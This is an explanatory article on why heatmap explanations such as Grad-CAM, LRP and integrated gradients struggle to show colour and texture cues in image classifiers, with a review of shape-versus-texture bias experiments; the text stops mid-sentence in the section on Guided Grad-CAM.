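# Why heatmap explanations struggle to show colour and texture in image classifiers

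## What do heatmap explanations show, and what is a global cue?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "soup bowl". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules that lead to a given label. A heatmap explanation, or saliency map, is one way to find out what a label was based on. It is a grid of numbers the size of the picture, and each number measures how much one position in the picture mattered to one prediction. Software then overlays the grid on the photograph as colours. Heatmaps are the most common explanations that mark regions of a picture, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

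Heatmaps show the evidence a classifier uses well when that evidence is an object, but much less well when it is a colour, a texture, the lighting or the sharpness of the picture. This is partly because of how a classifier handles an image.

### From picture to class score

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, because each pixel has three colour channels, with one number each for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the running example of a 32 by 32 pixel picture, which has 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a class score for each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities.

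The "CNN" in the lecture's title is a convolutional neural network, the type of classifier for which researchers designed most of the well-known heatmap methods. It uses small filters, which in the lecture cover 5 by 5 pixels and all three colour channels, so each has 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies these weights by the 75 numbers beneath them, adds the products and a constant, and stores the sum. Sliding a filter over the 32 by 32 picture produces a 28 by 28 grid of sums, called a feature map. Its values are high wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern.

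Each layer of the network has many filters, each of which produces a feature map, and the next layer runs its own filters over those maps. Some networks use pooling between layers to shrink each map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. Stacking layers and pooling let later filters respond to larger parts of the picture. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, a value in the third layer depends on a 7 by 7 block of pixels. In trained networks, the first filters often respond to edges at a certain angle or to opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

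So in a stack of feature maps, the map with the high value indicates the pattern, and the value's position within that map indicates where the pattern is.

Li and colleagues note that another design, the transformer, has taken over much of computer vision since 2021. Heatmap methods for transformers also produce a grid of places.

### Attribution: dividing up a score

An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one input element. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the standard definition, which compares an input x, with elements x₁ to xₙ, to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". The attributions are the numbers a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to the baseline. They argue that people already assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have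 happened without the cause. For object recognition, their baseline is a black image.

Some methods also satisfy a condition known as completeness:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

If a photograph of an orange scores 9 for "orange" and a black image scores 1, a complete method divides the 8-point difference among the pixels, and some shares can be negative. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive share as evidence for the class and a negative share as evidence against it.

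Not every heatmap divides up a score. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* puts Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, in a separate group that measures how sensitive the prediction is to a change in the input. Even where completeness holds, it fixes only the total of the shares and doesn't guarantee that a person can tell from them what kind of evidence produced them.

### Localised cues and global cues

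A saddle is good evidence that a picture shows a horse. It is a localised cue, like an ear or a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. The evidence sits in one bounded part of the picture, and covering that part removes it.

A global cue is a property of a large area or of the whole picture, such as hue, lightness, texture, contrast or blur. The colour of an orange is one example. Covering either half of the fruit leaves the colour visible on the other half, so no single patch of peel is the location of the colour. The distinction between global and local cues is a matter of degree, since an orange's colour stops at its edges.

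Colour and texture complicate the distinction between local and global cues because networks detect them locally. A filter that responds to orange against blue does so at particular positions, like any other filter. But a single orange pixel is weak evidence for anything, and a single dark hair is weak evidence for fur. The response becomes informative when it recurs over an area.

For texture there is a precise version of this idea. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by how strongly each pair of feature maps responds at the same places:

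Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the value of feature map i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every map leaves G unchanged, so G records which features occur together but not where. Gatys and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its G matched that of a photographed texture. The results were almost indistinguishable from the original texture, although the arrangement was new. Even the average of each feature map in five layers, 1,024 numbers in total, was enough to produce textures they considered interesting. Colour has a simpler counterpart in the colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each colour, regardless of position.

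These statistics do not capture everything people mean by a texture word. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used them to sort 5,640 photographs into 47 groups, then compared these with 47 human labels such as "striped" and "woven". The best match across twelve networks carried about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the labels. Still, a texture is a regularity over an area, and the position of any one element hardly matters.

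The word "global" has two meanings in this field. Wan and colleagues use *global explanation* for one that describes the behaviour of a whole model, often as a summary over a dataset, and *local explanation* for one that concerns a single input. In "global cue", the word refers to the cue's extent within one picture. A heatmap of one photograph is therefore a local explanation even when the cue behind the prediction is global.

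### Where the evidence lay, and what about it mattered

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a picture as an orange may want to know which part of the picture affected the result. They may also want to know which of that part's properties mattered, since the same patch of peel is orange, pitted, shiny and part of a round outline.

A heatmap can answer only the first of these questions. Each cell has a position, which shows where the evidence is, and a value, which shows how much there is. In some methods the value can also be negative, which marks evidence against the class. The cell doesn't record a property such as colour or texture.

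Different patterns fill different feature maps inside the network, but an ordinary heatmap adds their contributions together at each place, so it doesn't show which patterns contributed. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this loss in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with three portraits that a network had sorted by age. All three heatmaps highlight the region around the eyes, although different features led to each label. When they separated the contributions of individual detectors, they traced the youngest label (3–7) to large irises and round eyes. The label 25–32 came from more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows, and the label 60+ came from wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose.

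In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe how a standard network, ResNet50, labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap of the prediction did not explain why. Their method, which looks for recurring concepts in the network's responses, found "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that people in training photographs of shovels often wear ski pants to clear snow from a driveway.

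*Explaining in Style* (2021) says that heatmaps are useful for finding which objects contributed to a label, but that they explain size and colour poorly because these attributes have no specific location. It adds that a heatmap can mark an area to change without showing how to change it. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag make the same criticism of how heatmaps explain colour, pattern and texture. In *ConEx* (2026), Elisha, Barkan and colleagues still list the weak link between important pixels and meaningful concepts as a limitation of many current methods.

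All of these papers introduce a rival kind of explanation, which creates a strong incentive to pick examples in which heatmaps do badly. But the argument that heatmaps have no slot for colour or texture doesn't depend on the examples, because it follows from the heatmap format.

A viewer can tell from a heatmap which property mattered when the marked region contains one obvious thing, such as a saddle, and the network responded to that thing. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) points out that a person may see one thing in the highlighted area when the model has picked up another. This mistake is easy to make with colour and texture, because they share their pixels with an object that has a name. A viewer who sees a highlighted patch on a fox will probably think "fox" before thinking "reddish-brown".

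Heatmaps can also be ambiguous when the evidence is confined to a small area. A red stripe on a bird's head is as localised as a saddle, but a heatmap that marks the stripe doesn't show whether its colour or its shape affected the classification. Global cues are even harder to show because they have no clear location.

### Wrong place, right place, every place

When the cue is a colour or a texture, a heatmap can turn out in three ways, which call for different responses from the person reading it.

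A heatmap may mark the wrong place. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports that, for the network VGG-16, the concept "fur" was highly significant to the label "bear", while Grad-CAM concentrated on the animal's head and feet. For "golf ball", the concept "grass" had some relevance, but the heatmaps mainly marked the ball. These maps would mislead a reader about which evidence the network used. However, the importance of fur was estimated with the explanation method that the paper proposes. If that method is inaccurate, the Grad-CAM map could be correct.

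A heatmap can also mark the right place without showing which property of it mattered to the classifier. Achtibat and colleagues show a heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, in which the black eye and red stripe stand out. Their detector-by-detector analysis confirmed that "black eyes" and "red spot" were important, and the reference pictures for those detectors suggested that colour was a large part of what they responded to. A reader with only the heatmap would need a further test to establish the role of colour.

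The same bird also shows how a heatmap can understate a texture. In the detector analysis, the most relevant feature for the prediction was the dotted texture, mostly on the torso, yet the head dominates the heatmap. Part of the reason may be that a heatmap shows evidence per pixel, so a cue that covers a large area can contribute a lot in total and still look faint. Suppose the dots contribute 6 points spread over 3,000 pixels and the stripe contributes 2 points over 200 pixels. The dots get 0.002 per pixel and the stripe 0.01, so the stripe looks five times as bright even though it contributes a third as much.

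If a classifier relies on the overall tint or blur of a photograph, every pixel carries a little of the evidence, so an accurate heatmap highlights the whole image. Such a map is correct but nearly useless, and it looks much like the output of a method that has failed. Researchers commonly treat diffuse maps as a defect.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the network used, and nobody knows that for ordinary photographs. *Saliency Maps* discusses a picture of ramen that VGG-16 correctly labelled "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One method highlighted eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The chapter gives a plausible explanation for each map and concludes that there is no way to choose between them. Experimenters therefore plant cues by adding a signal to the training pictures, so that they know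 the right answer in advance.

### Which question a heatmap answers

"Why this label?" can mean several different questions, which Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort along two axes in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. The first is the reference frame, which is pointwise if the question is about one label alone and contrastive if it compares that label with another. The second is granularity, which is whether the question is about a single class or a group of related classes.

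| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are also possible, such as why a sports car and not any other car. For one photograph of a sports car, Elisha and colleagues used Grad-CAM and two variants of it to compute separate maps for that question, for "why sports car?" and for "why sports car and not convertible?". None of the three maps is the only explanation of the photograph, and a reader who doesn't know which question a map was computed for can easily misread it. In their example, a map that highlights the texture of fur may be informative about husky versus shih-tzu but irrelevant to dog versus cat.

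Colour and texture matter most for the finest distinctions in this scheme. Elisha and colleagues name fur pattern and blue eyes as the traits that separate huskies from other dogs. They also think heatmaps work least well for fine distinctions, because closely related classes share so many features.

But the answer to the sharper question is still a set of places. The way Elisha and colleagues score the maps also tests only places. They black out the most highly marked pixels, from 10% of the picture up to 90%, and record how the predictions change. Blacking out a pixel removes its colour and its part in any texture or outline all at once, so a good score confirms that the place matters but doesn't identify which property matters there. They also tried blurring the pixels, which would destroy a fine texture but keep much of the colour. Comparing the two treatments might have begun to separate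 the cues, but they used the comparison only to check that their overall trends held.

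## How much do image classifiers rely on colour and texture?

It would hardly matter that heatmaps struggle to show colour and texture if classifiers used little besides outlines. Blacking out pixels can't show whether they do, so experimenters alter one property across a whole picture, leave the others as intact as they can, and check whether the classifier still gives the right label.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

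In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make pictures in which shape and texture support different labels. Style transfer keeps the layout of one photograph but adjusts its texture statistics to match those of another. In their best-known example, they gave a cat the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the altered one "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

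The full test had 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. Geirhos and colleagues used only source photographs that all four of their networks had labelled correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The score, known as shape bias, ignores answers that fit neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

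People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture depends heavily on the training pictures.

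One reason for the preference may be that classifying ImageNet pictures doesn't require much else. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that compute class scores separately for each small patch and then average them, ignoring how the patches are arranged. On pictures 224 pixels wide, the right label was among the network's top five for 87.6% of photographs with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

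But local evidence is not always texture. The strongest patches for "flamingo" showed beaks. Those for "tench", a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch. Brendel and Bethge came closer to isolating texture when they scrambled photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

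Even a network that classifies by texture can contain information about shape. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) made some pairs of pictures with the same silhouette but different textures, and others with the same texture but different objects. A value inside the network that stays similar across same-silhouette pairs probably encodes shape, and one that stays similar across same-texture pairs probably encodes texture. They estimated that 349 of the 2,048 values in the last stage of a ResNet-50 encoded shape (17.0%) and 692 encoded texture (33.8%). In the first stage, the shares were 12.5% for shape and 42.2% for texture.

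### Grey and wrongly coloured pictures

Style transfer copies a texture's colours along with its pattern, so cue-conflict images reveal little about the effect of colour alone. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained networks on six collections of naturally coloured pictures and tested them on pictures in three versions: the original, a greyscale copy, and a copy with the colour channels switched. Switching the channels can turn a strawberry blue, but it preserves outlines and texture.

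Networks trained from scratch did best on images in their original colours, worse on greyscale images and worst on images with the wrong colours. Misleading colour did more harm than missing colour, which suggests that the networks treat colour as evidence for a label. The drop in performance depended more on the dataset than on the network's design. For example, greyscale hurt the recognition of bird species much more than that of cat and dog breeds. Pretraining on ImageNet and randomly changing colours during training both reduced the dependence on colour.

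Colour matters on ImageNet too. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% on greyscale pictures and dropped sharply when they rotated all the hues by certain angles. According to *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), recolouring whole ImageNet pictures also lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer but had no effect on DETR, a transformer that locates objects.

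### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a general texture bias with a new experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the cue-conflict pictures favoured texture because the transferred textures brought colour and pieces of outline with them and covered the background as well as the object. The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged participants towards shape.

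Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

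| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned pictures) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

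Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape, though better training reduces that dependence.

One problem with this conclusion is that shuffling adds artificial lines where tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on the shuffled ones, so the lines alone could account for about half of the drop in score.

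It's also unclear whether "local shape" and "texture" differ here. The tiles in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so almost every 33-pixel patch, the size BagNets use, would cross a boundary between tiles. Shuffling the tiles therefore destroys much of the local evidence that people had cited for the texture hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues had also defined texture broadly, so that many bottles side by side form a "bottle texture". The outline of one of those bottles would count as local shape in the 2025 experiment.

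The photographs were also easy to classify. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, and the 16 categories were as broad as "dog" and "bird". When they repeated the test across all 1,000 ImageNet labels, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of its original level after texture filtering, and to 24% after local shape was disrupted. Texture probably matters more when a classifier has to separate similar breeds or species.

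### Why the two tests can disagree

Cue conflict tests measure preference, or which cue a classifier follows when two cues support different labels, while suppression tests measure reliance, or how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. A classifier can strongly prefer a cue without relying on it.

Suppose that fur adds 6 points to the score for "cat", a cat's outline adds 4, and no other label scores above 3. If elephant skin likewise adds 6 points to "elephant", the classifier follows texture whenever texture and shape conflict, and its shape bias is zero. But on an ordinary photograph of a cat, removing either the fur or the outline still leaves "cat" with the highest score, so suppressing texture would show no reliance on it.

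Suppression has a problem of its own, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to fix. If shuffling destroys more useful information than filtering, it will cause a larger loss even in a classifier that relies on both cues equally. They measured the damage with a set of handcrafted image features that doesn't depend on the classifiers. For these features they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and then:

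damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

Researchers weakened texture with a blur and shape with a smooth warp. When the blur and the warp did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

However, Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the comparison. At their example settings, before any matching for damage, the blur hurt four of the five networks more than the warp did. Measurements by Burgert and colleagues also show that the blur harms outlines more than a bilateral filter does. The reversal may therefore come partly from the choice of alterations, and which cue classifiers rely on more is still unsettled.

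The shape-bias score is also problematic because it ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels, 4% of answers on the cue-conflict pictures matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so the score was based on a quarter of the answers.

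Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,000 pictures, on which the texture preference of a ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. They chose categories whose shape and texture networks could recognise well, which may have pushed the result towards an even split. Among the ResNet-50s they tested, those that made better use of both cues also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

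### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers generally lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when a cue disappears. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under blur and 96% in greyscale, compared with 68% and 91% for the five convolutional networks.

But transformers differ greatly from one another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested them with picture puzzles. Each puzzle has 16 tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. The two pictures contain the same local textures, so a network has to use the arrangement to label both correctly. A transformer trained on ordinary labels solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, a similar transformer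 trained to match pictures with text, solved 77.8%, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

Doshi and colleagues also found that training on repainted pictures barely improved the puzzle score, even though it raises shape bias. A network can get a higher shape bias by using texture less, without getting better at using the arrangement of parts. This may partly explain the jump in shape bias from 22% to 81% in the original experiment.

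Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, also favour shape more than older classifiers do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, ran the cue-conflict test on models from around 2023 and 2024, such as LLaVA and GPT-4V. When the models chose from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move it as low as 49% or as high as 72%, so the wording can change which cue a model's answer is based on, even for the same picture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in classifiers trained with language guidance, so language may also increase shape bias when used during training.

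### Reliance depends on the pictures

Researchers dispute which cue dominates, but these experiments all show that classifiers use several cues and that training changes how much they rely on each. Removing colour or texture usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but colour alone is rarely enough to classify images well. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed both shape and texture in natural photographs, accuracy almost collapsed.

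Reliance on colour and texture also varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues ran their suppression tests on ResNet-50s for five collections each of natural photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. For natural photographs, disrupting local shape reduced performance by far the most, though some ImageNet labels, such as "zebra", "spider's web" and "guacamole", depended unusually little on local shape.

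Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy for all the medical collections except a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Weakening texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but only a little for images of the retina or skin. The remote-sensing classifiers depended most on texture, probably because repeated patterns define categories such as fields and residential areas. They were also noticeably less accurate without colour.

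Part of this contrast comes from training, because the networks for natural photographs were pretrained on ImageNet and the others were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet too, the losses from weakening texture or removing colour shrank by up to 20%, but the broad pattern remained. A heatmap's inability to show colour is therefore a bigger problem for a classifier of tissue slides than for one of household objects.

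## How do Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, LRP and SHAP make a heatmap?

A classifier that relies on the colour of tissue slides contains a lot of information about that colour, but every heatmap method has to merge the colour channels and feature maps into one number per position at some step. The methods differ in where and how they do this, which affects how much of that information a reader could still recover.

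### The plain gradient map

The simplest heatmap shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In such a classifier, the size of a weight shows how much the corresponding number matters. A neural network is more complicated, but for tiny changes to a given picture it behaves almost like a weighted sum. The weights in that sum make up the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with each input number. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one pass from the class score back to the pixels.

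The gradient has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel. To get a single value, Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

Here i and j give the pixel's position and c is the colour channel. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +0.8 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.5 for blue, so a redder pixel would raise the score. At a second pixel it is −0.8, −0.7 and −0.7, so a darker pixel would raise the score. Both pixels get a value of 0.8 and look identical in the heatmap.

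The map keeps each pixel's position at full resolution but loses the direction of the change and the colour channel. This loss is avoidable, since the raw gradient contains both. Because the map might mark only an object's most distinctive part, Simonyan and colleagues later outlined whole objects by extending the marked area with software that groups pixels of similar colour. The software took this colour information from the photograph rather than from the network.

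A gradient also measures how much the output would change if an input changed, rather than how much that input contributed to the output. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a weighted sum has the same gradient for every picture. A classifier that only added up the red in a photograph would have the same gradient map for a tomato and a cucumber. Multiplying each weight by its input, wᵢxᵢ, fixes this for a weighted sum. The product is called gradient × input.

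### Integrated gradients and LIME

Integrated gradients is the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed alongside their definition of attribution. It averages the gradient over a series of pictures between the baseline x′ and the photograph x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

With a black baseline, the series shows the photograph fading in from black. The attributions can be positive or negative, and they satisfy completeness. Each colour channel of each pixel has its own attribution, although software usually combines a pixel's three attributions to draw a map.

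Even the separate values for each channel don't quite show colour. A white pixel has the same red value as a pure red one, so a positive attribution for the red channel could reflect brightness instead of redness. A channel that already equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, whatever it contributed to the colour.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, doesn't need access to the network's internals. The software usually divides the image into patches and makes many copies with random patches hidden. It records the class score of each copy, then fits a weighted sum to these scores, with one weight per patch. Samek and colleagues note that collecting these copies can take a lot of computation and that the result may depend on which copies the software tried.

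As with blacking out pixels, hiding a patch removes every cue in it at once, so each LIME weight is a joint score.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works with feature maps instead of pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to the last convolutional layer, where detectors respond to complex things such as object parts but the maps still have a spatial layout. In VGG-16, this layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells.

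First, Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The weight is an estimate of how much the class score would rise if the detector responded more strongly.

Next, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds all the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

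L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only evidence in favour of the class. Cells with negative totals probably belong to other objects, and the maps located the right object less accurately without the ReLU.

Finally, software enlarges the 14 by 14 map to the size of the photograph by blending between neighbouring cells. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The software also rescales the values before turning them into colours.

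### A worked example with two feature maps

Suppose a network's last layer has only two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 cells. One responds to orange colour and the other to round edges. For the class "orange", the gradients in the colour map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients in the edge map are 1.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, so its weight is 1.

| Cell | Orange colour | Round edge | Heat |
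|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three cells have the same heat for different reasons. The top left is hot only because of its colour, the top right only because of an edge, and the bottom left because of both equally. The heatmap shows only the sum, so a reader can't tell whether colour or an edge produced the heat. A grey ball with edge values of 2, 2, 2 and 0 and no orange would produce the same heatmap if the weights stayed the same.

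Before the sum, the contributions of colour and shape were still separate. The colour map contributed 0.5 × 6 = 3 points and the edge map 1 × 3 = 3, so the prediction depended equally on colour and shape. Software could report these totals, but in a real network they would belong to 512 unlabelled detectors, and someone would have to work out what each one responds to.

The ReLU removes more information. If a third feature map responds to blue and has a weight of −1, a round edge on a blue ball might add 2 points to a cell while the blue subtracts 2. The cell ends up at zero, like a cell of empty background, although it contained strong evidence both for and against "orange".

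Rescaling can hide a global cue completely. If an orange cast over the whole photograph adds 3 points to every cell, heat values of 2, 2, 2 and 0 become 5, 5, 5 and 3. Software that subtracts the smallest value and divides by the largest remaining one displays 1, 1, 1 and 0 with or without the cast, even though the cast contributed 12 of the 18 points of heat.

The map also can't show texture patterns finer than a 16-pixel cell, so fur can make a cell hot without its pattern appearing in the map.

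Grad-CAM handles colour well when the label names the colour. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked "What color is the firehydrant?" For the answer "red", the map marked the red lower part of the hydrant. For "yellow" it marked the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. These maps are easy to understand because the answer names the colour and the map only has to show where it is, whereas a label such as "orange" (the fruit) or "fox" doesn't specify which property of the marked area mattered.

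### Heat where the network cannot look

Averaging the gradients also discards information about place, which a heatmap is supposed to show. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau demonstrated this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a modified version of VGG-16. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels have no effect on the class scores. After training on ImageNet, the network still had the right label among its top five for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this change.

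Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of test pictures, one from ImageNet photographs and one with an image generator. Each picture had one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blocked part. They scored each heatmap by dividing the overall size of its values in the blocked part (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct heatmap scores 0%, and a heatmap with equal heat everywhere would score about 49%.

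Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the first set and 21.6% on the second, so it placed substantial heat on objects that could not have influenced the prediction. Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%. Only HiResCAM, a variant by Draelos and Carin, scored 0.

The cause is that Grad-CAM has a single weight for a whole feature map. If a detector matters at the top of the picture, its average gradient is positive, and Grad-CAM applies this weight everywhere the detector responds, including places that later layers ignore. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead:

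L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j))

In the example with two feature maps, this changes the heat from 2, 2, 2 and 0 to 3.2, 1, 2.4 and 0. The heat's location is now more accurate, but the formula still adds the colour map to the edge map.

This flaw could be particularly misleading for colour. If a network used the orange colour of a fruit in the centre of the picture but not that of the wall behind it, Grad-CAM could highlight both because the same detector responds to both.

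However, not every network is vulnerable to this error. Many newer designs, including ResNet-50, average each feature map over all positions just before the final layer. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree in this case, as long as they use the layer just before the feature maps are averaged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also deliberately built their network to ignore a whole strip of the picture, which ordinary networks rarely do, so their experiment proves that the error can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

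### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse Grad-CAM map with a finer one from guided backpropagation, a method that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced to visualise what a network's detectors respond to. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients travel back through the ReLUs inside a network. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through if the unit was active when the network processed the picture. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive:

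Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ if fₗ > 0 and Rₗ₊₁ > 0, otherwise 0

Here fₗ is the unit's input in the forward pass and Rₗ₊₁ is the signal it receives in the backward pass. If an active unit receives a gradient of −2, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2, whereas guided backpropagation passes on 0. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient, but the pictures are much sharper.

The extra condition removes evidence against the class at every layer. A stricter variant in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) shows a pixel only if an unbroken path of active units and positive derivatives connects it to the output. Many colour detectors work by contrast, for example by adding red and subtracting blue. The stricter variant could show the red half of such a detector in the map, but the blue half would disappear.

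Guided backpropagation has another weakness, which is that its maps are nearly identical for different classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map both show both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the two methods pixel by pixel:

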